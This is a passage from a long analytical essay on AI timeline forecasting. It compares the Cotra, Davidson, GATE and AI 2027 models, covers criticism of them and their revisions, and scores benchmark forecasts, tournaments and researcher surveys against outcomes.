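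A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the statement covers most of the models, so the largest ones may have used more. The figure includes both pre-training and the later stages of training.

Faster algorithmic progress does not by itself imply an earlier date, because analysts such as Ho and colleagues estimate it as the growth in capability that added compute does not explain. Suppose they believed that a company's physical compute was growing fourfold a year when it was really growing twofold. To explain the same gains, algorithms must have improved 12-fold a year instead of sixfold. Effective compute still grew 24-fold a year, so if both trends continue, the wait is still about 7 years. The EIA's errors in GDP and in energy per dollar of GDP offset each other for a similar reason.

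The split between physical compute and algorithms matters if the two trends diverge. If physical compute stopped growing while algorithms kept improving at their old rate, the wait would be about 13 years at sixfold and 9 years at 12-fold.

But algorithms might not keep improving at their old rate, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in compute, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. Suppose growth in physical compute falls from fourfold to twofold a year. If algorithms still improve sixfold a year, the wait in the example rises from 7 to 9 years. If their improvement slows in proportion, to about 2.4-fold a year, the wait rises to 14.5 years.

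Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks progress could speed up even without much larger training runs as AI takes over more research on algorithms, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Whitfill and colleagues' model excludes this kind of feedback by construction.

Data from inside Anthropic have not settled the question. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that AI had caused 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in the company's research and development. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company would also buy more computers for its researchers if they became more productive. Allowing for this reduces AI's share to below 50 percent. The two estimates differ mainly in an assumption about the company's behaviour.

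### Cotra's update and a later report card

Two years after the report, Cotra forecast an earlier date using the same basic method. She gave transformative AI a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative", thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough, and had seen AI improve surprisingly fast. Possible regulation and the enormous investment required were reasons to expect a later date.

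Cotra's update shortened the forecast by about ten years. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten noticed that it made about five changes, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. One of them, lowering the threshold for what counts as transformative AI, differs from the rest because it changes what the forecast is about.

The retrospective attributes most of the original error to underestimating algorithmic progress. It relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the inputs of Cotra's model and a later one with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year in both models but 10.7-fold in the data, because physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold and algorithms improved threefold. In the example with a gap of 10¹⁰, the faster growth shortens the wait from 18 years to 10.

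Cotra's assumed rates imply that physical compute would grow about 2.8-fold a year, which was also too low. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the growth shortfall's effect on the date, and physical compute accounts for a quarter. The forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close, which is impressive given how much companies have since spent on data centres.

The rate for algorithms was far off because it was based on an image-recognition task that was easy by 2019, when researchers had already found most of the simple improvements. Training the most advanced AI models was much harder and left more to improve. Astral Codex Ten cites later research in which the measured speed of algorithmic progress varied about tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

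Several critics had noticed the weakness earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model depended on one or two parameters and that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in 2022 that algorithms would probably improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic progress and the price of computation. Cotra discussed which parameters mattered most and let readers vary them, but the published distribution assigned less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the current median.

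The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the whole approach, partly because he expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. In early 2026, Astral Codex Ten judged that this had not happened, though his expectation of an earlier date now looks more accurate than Cotra's median.

### Davidson's model and GATE

The later model in Crox's report card was Tom Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model of 2023. Davidson kept Cotra's method for estimating the required computation and added feedback from AI to AI research. The model divides software and hardware research into many tasks and assumes that AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. Automating these tasks speeds up research, which raises effective compute further.

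Two inputs are specific to this feedback. One is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20 percent of the tasks and AI that can do all of them. The other is how much harder improvements become to find as the easy ones run out. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a gap of a factor of 10,000 takes four years to close without any speed-up, and a factor of 100 million takes eight.

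Adding the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. When Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures for compute and algorithms, the date moved to 2030. The new structure therefore moved the date by about 10 years and the new inputs by about 13. These amounts depend on the order in which the changes are made, because faster growth also brings the feedback forward, but they suggest that the inputs mattered at least as much as the most important change in method.

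The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which builds timeline models itself, gives slightly different dates. It puts Davidson's original median at 2040 and the updated median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Crox's rerun resembles a rerun with actual inputs, except that nobody knows yet when AI will reach the threshold. The rerun therefore shows how much the date depends on the inputs, but not how much error remains. One of the "actual" inputs is also an estimate. If algorithms improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, the corrected date would be even earlier.

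Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, combines the same approach with a model of the economy, so that the effects of automation on output feed back into AI progress. With its median parameters, it gives 2034. Like Davidson's model, it depends heavily on the compute requirement and the gap between partial and full automation, so an error in either would carry over. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* presents GATE as a framework for understanding how AI develops, and says realistic predictions would require calibrating it with real-world data.

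### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story about AI becoming superintelligent within a few years. An accompanying timelines model estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person.

One version of the model started from METR's measurements of time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given success rate. The modellers took a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80 percent success rate and calculated when repeated doublings would bring it to the level they thought a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland set this threshold at ten years, and his co-author Nikola set it at one and a half months.

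The modellers gave about 40 percent probability to exponential growth, with a constant doubling time, and about 40 percent to growth in which each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. They called the latter superexponential. At the central estimate, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05 and the one after that about 3.6. Even infinitely many doublings then take only

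4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The most detailed criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) by titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. Titotal points out that the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of its starting value or the threshold. A Reddit user had started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds, about 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

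The superexponential curve also made the modellers' disagreement about the threshold less important. Assuming a 2,000-hour working year, the gap between Nikola's threshold and Lifland's adds about 28 months to the timeline on the exponential curve but only 8 on the superexponential one, before counting any speed-up from AI's help with research.

The first doubling time and the 10 percent reduction therefore determine the date on this curve. The horizon becomes infinite after 90 months with a 5 percent reduction and after 30 months with a 15 percent reduction. The simulation varied the doubling time but originally kept the reduction fixed at 10 percent, so the range of dates it reported left out one of the largest sources of uncertainty. A graph on the project's website used 15 percent, and titotal found that the graph did not come from the model.

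Past data could not determine the shape of the curve. METR had measured only 11 AI models, and the critique fits two three-parameter curves to them that match the data about equally well. One gives an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gives a horizon of a few months.

The modellers preferred a different version, which began by forecasting when AI would reach the top human score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks. They described fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores, but titotal found that the code never used the result. Instead, each forecaster had entered a range of dates by hand. The modellers had also tested the curve with maximum scores between 1.75 and 2.25 and found that the choice hardly mattered. But they needed the date at which AI reached 1.5, and a maximum of 1.4 would have meant it never did. Like the IIASA team when it doubled the cost of every kind of electricity,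 they had tested a change that could not alter the result much.

Both versions also assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Nikola's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3 to 30 percent.

### The modellers' reply

Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo accepted several of these points and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that the graph misrepresented the model and withdrew one of their arguments for superexponential growth. They also promised to explain that they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgment. Lifland had already posted an updated version that treated the 10 percent as uncertain.

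They defended the main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. The updated model had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave a 25 to 40 percent chance by the end of 2027. Without any built-in superexponential growth, the chance would fall but remain above 10 percent. They conceded that their choice of superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary, but Lifland intuitively found titotal's alternative less plausible. They also thought the case for superexponential growth was stronger at long horizons, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks.

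The underlying disagreement was about what to do when there are no data. titotal thought that a model with many parameters and 11 data points should be simpler, and that METR's plain exponential was easier to defend. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that leaving out something important, such as AI's help with research, would be worse than guessing its size. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* takes a middle position, welcoming the critique but arguing that titotal in places demands too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* supports titotal on the curve. Its author was suspicious enough of superexponential growth to set its probability to about zero when trying out the code.

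Ascher had warned that leaving a factor out of a model is itself an assumption, but also that including poorly understood factors adds error, so both sides could cite him. There are too few data to show whose curve is right, but they do show that confidence in any single date came mostly from the modellers' judgment.

### The successor and a simpler rival

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model. The new version links time horizon to effective compute and allows for slower future growth in compute and labour. It then models three stages in which AI takes over coding, then the choice of research directions, and finally its own improvement.

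The median date for full automation of coding moved back by three to five years. AI Futures Project attributes most of this to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and says the new modelling affected its views more than new data did. This was a change of method, so Ascher's first claim does not always hold for these models.

The assumption about how much easier or harder each doubling gets still has a very large effect. The new model replaces the fixed 10 percent with an adjustable parameter, and Thomas Kwa of METR found in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing it could move the model's forecast for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

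The current doubling time matters too. After the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in 2026, *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) set the forecasting model's doubling time to one month and left the other parameters unchanged. The forecasting model then gave January 2027 as the date for AI that can automate all AI research. The post warns that the doubling time may not stay constant. A forecaster who assumes that a burst of a few months will last could repeat the Danish road forecasters' mistake.

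Kwa's own model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and took about 15 hours to build and write up. It ignores time horizon and relates effective compute directly to the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

share automated = 1 / (1 + (E / effective compute)ᵛ)

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly the share rises after that. Kwa took 1/v to be between 1.5 and 4.2. Going from half of the tasks to 99 percent takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, and about 240 million times as much if it is 4.2. If physical compute grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithms improve fivefold, as the model assumes at the start, this increase takes 2.7 to 7.5 years. The full model reaches 99 percent sooner because automation speeds up research.

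Kwa varied each parameter in turn while drawing the others from their assumed ranges. Only v and the rate at which software improvements get harder to find had much effect. The relative importance of labour and compute made little difference because both grow quickly. The median date for 99 percent automation is 2032, but Kwa calls the parameter values educated guesses and puts little weight on the exact year.

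Kwa's model has a quarter of the parameters yet reaches a date close to those of more elaborate models, which fits Ascher's doubts about complexity. This agreement does not make the date much more certain, because Kwa based the model on the AI Futures Model and drew the guesses partly from other timeline models. GATE's 2034 date and the rerun of Davidson's model also assume that effective compute will keep growing quickly. If it did not, all of these dates would be later. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it, and whether either will happen is a matter of judgment.

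Past data is of little use for testing the most important part of these models. Kwa would have liked to run his model on data from before 2026, but AI did so little AI research before 2025 that there was almost nothing to compare.

### Why publish the models at all?

The modellers don't claim their models should settle the question of AI timelines. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses. With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to account for possible mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. His final range runs from 2027 at the 10th percentile to 2085 at the 90th, so his doubts about the model show up more in the width of the range than in the median.

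The main defence of timeline models is that they make assumptions explicit. People who forecast AI by intuition also hold beliefs about compute, algorithms and automation, but others cannot easily see those beliefs or replace one while keeping the rest. The AI Futures Project adds that building a model shows which arguments matter most and makes it easier to incorporate new data. Holden Karnofsky defended Cotra's report more modestly in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*. He acknowledged that the method lacked the long history of climate modelling but considered it the best available way to make a best guess, and he thought it more useful for setting bounds than for picking a year.

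The history of Cotra's report supports this defence. Because Cotra stated a rate of algorithmic progress and admitted how little work had gone into it, nostalgebraist and Hobbhahn could dispute that specific number, and Crox could later replace it and see how the date changed. If an expert had just answered "around 2050", critics could have disputed only that date.

Listing parameters is not always enough. Many readers saw only the headline date or the graph. The write-up of the AI 2027 model gave almost no equations, and titotal discovered by reading the code that the simulation did not use the RE-Bench curve.

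## How AI forecasts have fared and how fast they were revised

Nobody can score the dates from AI timeline models yet, but many shorter-term forecasts about AI can now be checked. Forecasters mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve at tests with clear answers, though they also made some large overestimates.

In one of the earliest successful AI forecasts, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the trend line in the 1995 edition of their textbook. The line correctly indicated that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, call this an exception in a poor record. They suggest that other forecasters did worse because they tried to predict general machine intelligence, which nobody had a way to measure.

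### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks, or standard tests, by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool.

In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) scored the first round of forecasts. On MATH, a set of contest problems, the forecasters expected the record to rise from 6.9 to 12.7 percent, but it reached 50.3. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1 percent, and the record was about 68. AI also did somewhat better than they expected at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat worse at classifying images altered to fool it.

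The MATH forecast missed partly because the record-setting result came out on the day the forecast was due. A day earlier, the record was still about 7 percent, and the same forecast would have been too high. The longer-term forecast was clearly wrong, though. It put the record only a little above 50 percent in 2025, which Steinhardt had considered surprisingly fast progress.

Other forecasters made the same mistake. Eli Lifland's forecast for MATH missed by even more than the Hypermind average. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, which gave only about a one-in-four chance that the record would be above 50.3 percent in 2026. These were judgmental forecasts, so they don't show that a formula would have failed too. But MATH was new and researchers had tried few models on it, so a formula would have had hardly any trend to extrapolate.

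The forecasters seem to have assumed that scores on a very hard test would rise gradually. No results on MATH contradicted this in 2021, so the first miss was not assumption drag. There was some warning in the results of other tests. One reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that the record on LAMBADA, a language test, had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year.

The second round is a better test of assumption drag because the assumption had visibly failed by then. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was again far too low. In mid-2022, its median for June 2023 was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing techniques would already give 74.2 percent. A reader asked whether the Hypermind average still included forecasts from the previous year that nobody had updated. If so, the average could have reflected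 an old assumption that the forecasters no longer believed.

Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 did well, as did the average on Metaculus, another forecasting platform. Steinhardt had published the reasoning as well as the numbers, and so could check both. The MATH forecast was nearly right, but it didn't account for larger models also training on more data, or for the possibility that the next record-holder might train on less mathematics than the last one. These omissions biased the forecast in opposite directions, so they may have partly cancelled out.

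### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on general forecasting questions, to make predictions about global risks and try to persuade one another. The tournament had 172 questions, of which 38 have been settled so far. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

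| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had scored 100 percent on that year's Olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

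The superforecasters' first answers on the MATH benchmark look like assumption drag. Around July 2022, they put the 95th percentile of their forecast for 2024 at 55 percent, although AI had just scored 50.3 percent. Steinhardt thinks they had missed the new result, perhaps because they ran out of time. They raised the forecast in the final round, and one comment cited Steinhardt's results as a warning not to underestimate progress, but the final forecasts were still much too low. The superforecasters had taken the latest score into account but apparently hadn't changed their view of how fast scores could rise.

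The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their median forecasts for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes, respectively, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. A general tendency to underestimate technology therefore can't explain their errors about AI.

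Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat either a forecast of no change or a simple extrapolation of the trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not beat extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute says these simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving trends. Predicting no change would have done badly on the AI benchmarks.

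### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about a much more distant milestone, high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, the combined forecast of 352 researchers gave an even chance of reaching it by about 2061. In 2022, the combined forecast of 738 researchers moved that date to about 2060. A year later, the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers moved it to 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

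The forecast date moved by about one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. That pattern fits assumption drag, since there was plenty of AI news before 2022. But ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and a large revision can be reasonable after a large surprise. The 2023 survey also covered authors from more conferences and journals.

The wording of the question affected forecasts more than the year of the survey did. In 2023, the researchers gave an even chance of machines being able to do every *task* by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close. The 69-year gap is about five times as large as the revision from 2022 to 2023, which suggests that many respondents had no settled assumption that could become outdated.

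A panel launched by the Forecasting Research Institute in November 2025 may make revisions easier to study. Its 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy answer new questions roughly every month. Because the same people forecast repeatedly, researchers can see how soon they respond to news, which is not possible with surveys of different people taken years apart.

### A survey of forecasts for 2025

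Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they expected much faster progress than the researchers did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | At time of forecast | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
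|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
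| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Part of the error in the revenue forecast came from an old starting figure. The survey's $4.7 billion baseline relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI, using later information, puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from the newer figure and remove $6 billion of the $14 billion error. The rest came from the growth rate, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold. It is unclear how much of the newer revenue data the forecasters could have seen, so only part of this error may count as drag.

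People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. A person can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think full automation is far away, so a year of scores is weak evidence of which group is right.

### Grading *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. It calculated a pace for each prediction, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast, and put the overall pace at about 0.65.

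The scenario had AI automating coding in early 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, it would take about 32 months (21 / 0.65), which moves the date to the end of 2027. This simple revision assumes that progress will continue at 65 percent of the predicted pace.

The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the expected gain. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also overestimated the score. Some argued that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve, and that AI companies would work hard on this test. The detailed scenario and the survey used different methods, but both forecasts were too high.

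Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain why scores fell short of the forecasts. Epoch AI doubted that flawed questions had held scores down to about 80 percent. But OpenAI said in February 2026 that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Forecasters who expected nearly 90 percent had to assume that the benchmark would accept correct solutions.

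Another prediction fell behind because the modellers had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025. METR later ran a randomised trial in which open-source programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The modellers lowered their estimate for early 2025 so much that their estimate for the end of the year was about the same as the scenario's original figure for early 2025.

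Other predictions did better. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. METR's time horizon at 80 percent success advanced at 1.04 times the pace of the central path in the authors' model, but only 0.66 times the pace in the mistaken graph that accompanied the scenario.

AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) later put the overall pace higher, at between 0.7 and 0.9. Part of the increase may come from the group no longer counting the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss.

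By November, one measure may have been ahead of schedule. The scenario had AI speeding up AI research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. But the scenario's figure covers only the speed-up caused by AI, and analysts disagree about how much of Anthropic's acceleration AI caused. If AI caused half of the increase, it would have sped up progress about 1.5-fold. Outsiders cannot easily check AI's share because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

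### METR's trend as a forecast

METR's time-horizon trend is AI's closest equivalent to the chess graph. To extend it, the analyst has to choose a doubling time, which is a core assumption, even though the extension looks mechanical.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written in early 2026, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year. At the start of 2026, the best measured horizon at 50 percent success was about five hours. The table shows how long that horizon would be a year later at each rate.

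| Assumed growth | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 210 days | 17 hours |
| Doubling every 185 days | 20 hours |
| Doubling every 135 days | 33 hours |
| Tenfold a year | 50 hours |

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast of this kind in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of a little less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case the faster recent growth was real. In February, Anthropic released a model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

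The January forecast shows some assumption drag, since the 2025 rate would have given 33 hours. But Cotra had reason to be cautious, because it was unclear whether the faster rate would last. The new measurement was also very uncertain, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true value was at the bottom of that range, there had been almost no progress since the previous model.

Giving recent news more weight would have been a mistake a year earlier. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that AI would reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, mainly because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Progress sped up by only about half, with no large jump. Someone who concluded from this that the long-run trend was safer than clever arguments would have been too cautious in early 2026.

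*METR time horizons now 10x year* also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. METR's November findings at Anthropic suggest faster progress instead, although they use a different measure and the prediction period still has a year left.

The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied METR's estimates of how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of 135 days, a shift that large would move a forecast date by only about five months.

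Even when the doubling time is steady, some doublings can be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Forecasters who extrapolate from the early doublings to longer tasks may be relying on an unusually easy stretch.

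The larger uncertainty is whether progress on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80 percent success, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in the *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

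These ratios reflect more than forecast error, because work inside a company is messier than METR's tasks. A forecaster can predict the trend correctly but wrongly assume that it applies to everything researchers do. METR's November update gives some support to this concern. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI kept improving exponentially at some tasks but was weaker where the work required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

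### Changing one's mind and staying put

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel greatly shortened his AI timeline in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it has advanced so quickly in mathematics.

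Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. Erdil saw about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The two forecasts don't directly contradict each other, since full automation may require more than expert-level thinking.

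How far someone should revise a forecast depends on what they expected beforehand, so the difference between Patel and Erdil may not mean that Patel dropped an outdated assumption and Erdil kept one. Suppose one theory is that skill in mathematics soon spreads to other work, and another is that it doesn't. A forecaster gives the first theory a 20 percent chance and thinks that rapid progress in mathematics is twice as likely if it is true. After seeing that progress, the forecaster should raise the chance to 33 percent. Someone who thinks the progress was equally likely under both theories should not change their estimate.

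Erdil's position may be closer to the second case. According to Epoch AI, Erdil regarded benchmarks as a less meaningful guide to full automation than Lifland did. On that view, impressive results in mathematics do not contradict a long timeline, though they would if Erdil had predicted that such results were far away. Erdil had argued for timelines of several decades, so a median fourteen years away may be a revision.

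Patel may have revised the forecast too late. Patel had argued that AI was becoming more impressive at the speed expected by people with short timelines, but more useful at the speed expected by people with long ones, and the jump in revenue during 2025 was already some evidence against the second part. The revision may also have gone too far. Computers can check answers in mathematics, and METR found AI weaker on work that can't be checked this way. If that weakness lasts, progress in mathematics will have been a poor guide to progress in everything else.

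Other forecasters have revised their timelines in both directions. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines during 2025. Then, in early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A reversal like this could mean that the forecasters respond promptly to news or that they overreact to it, whereas a long run of revisions in one direction would suggest that they update slowly.

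To identify assumption drag, an observer needs to know which result a forecaster had said would change their mind, and whether it did. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) comes close to providing this information. It splits the feedback from AI to AI research into stages and explains how much the new evidence changed Davidson's view of each. Davidson moved strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, because a shortage of computing power could still slow research later. Readers can check these reasons against later data more easily than they could check a single date.

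### Gaps in the record

Few long-range AI forecasts can be checked yet. Most of the tournament's questions are still open, and the next group will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the first questions and their views on long-term risk, so early accuracy is a poor guide to whose long-range forecasts to trust.

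The settled forecasts are also less independent than they look. The tournament's four AI results all depended on rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Recent revisions are not independent either. Mowshowitz says METR's report on Anthropic moved many people towards shorter timelines, and if the report is wrong, their forecasts will be wrong together.

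People also choose which forecasts to score, and when. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra revisited ten predictions roughly five months early, after deciding that one of them had failed. That prediction was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, and on closer inspection it was less clear that it had failed. Forecasters who check their work mainly after dramatic news will find more cases where they were too cautious.

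Even regular scoring can mislead. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded all 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48 percent hit rate could be excellent for bold predictions or poor for safe ones. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. Of the essay's eight major predictions, the scorecard rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to grade. Rating a prediction as on track is itself a forecast, because it assumes that the remaining progress will come on time.

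Scoring forecasts may also become harder as AI improves. In March, Cotra doubted that METR could create enough long software tasks to measure horizons through the end of the year. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Without a reliable measure, forecasters could keep an outdated growth rate for much longer than the two months Cotra took to abandon one.
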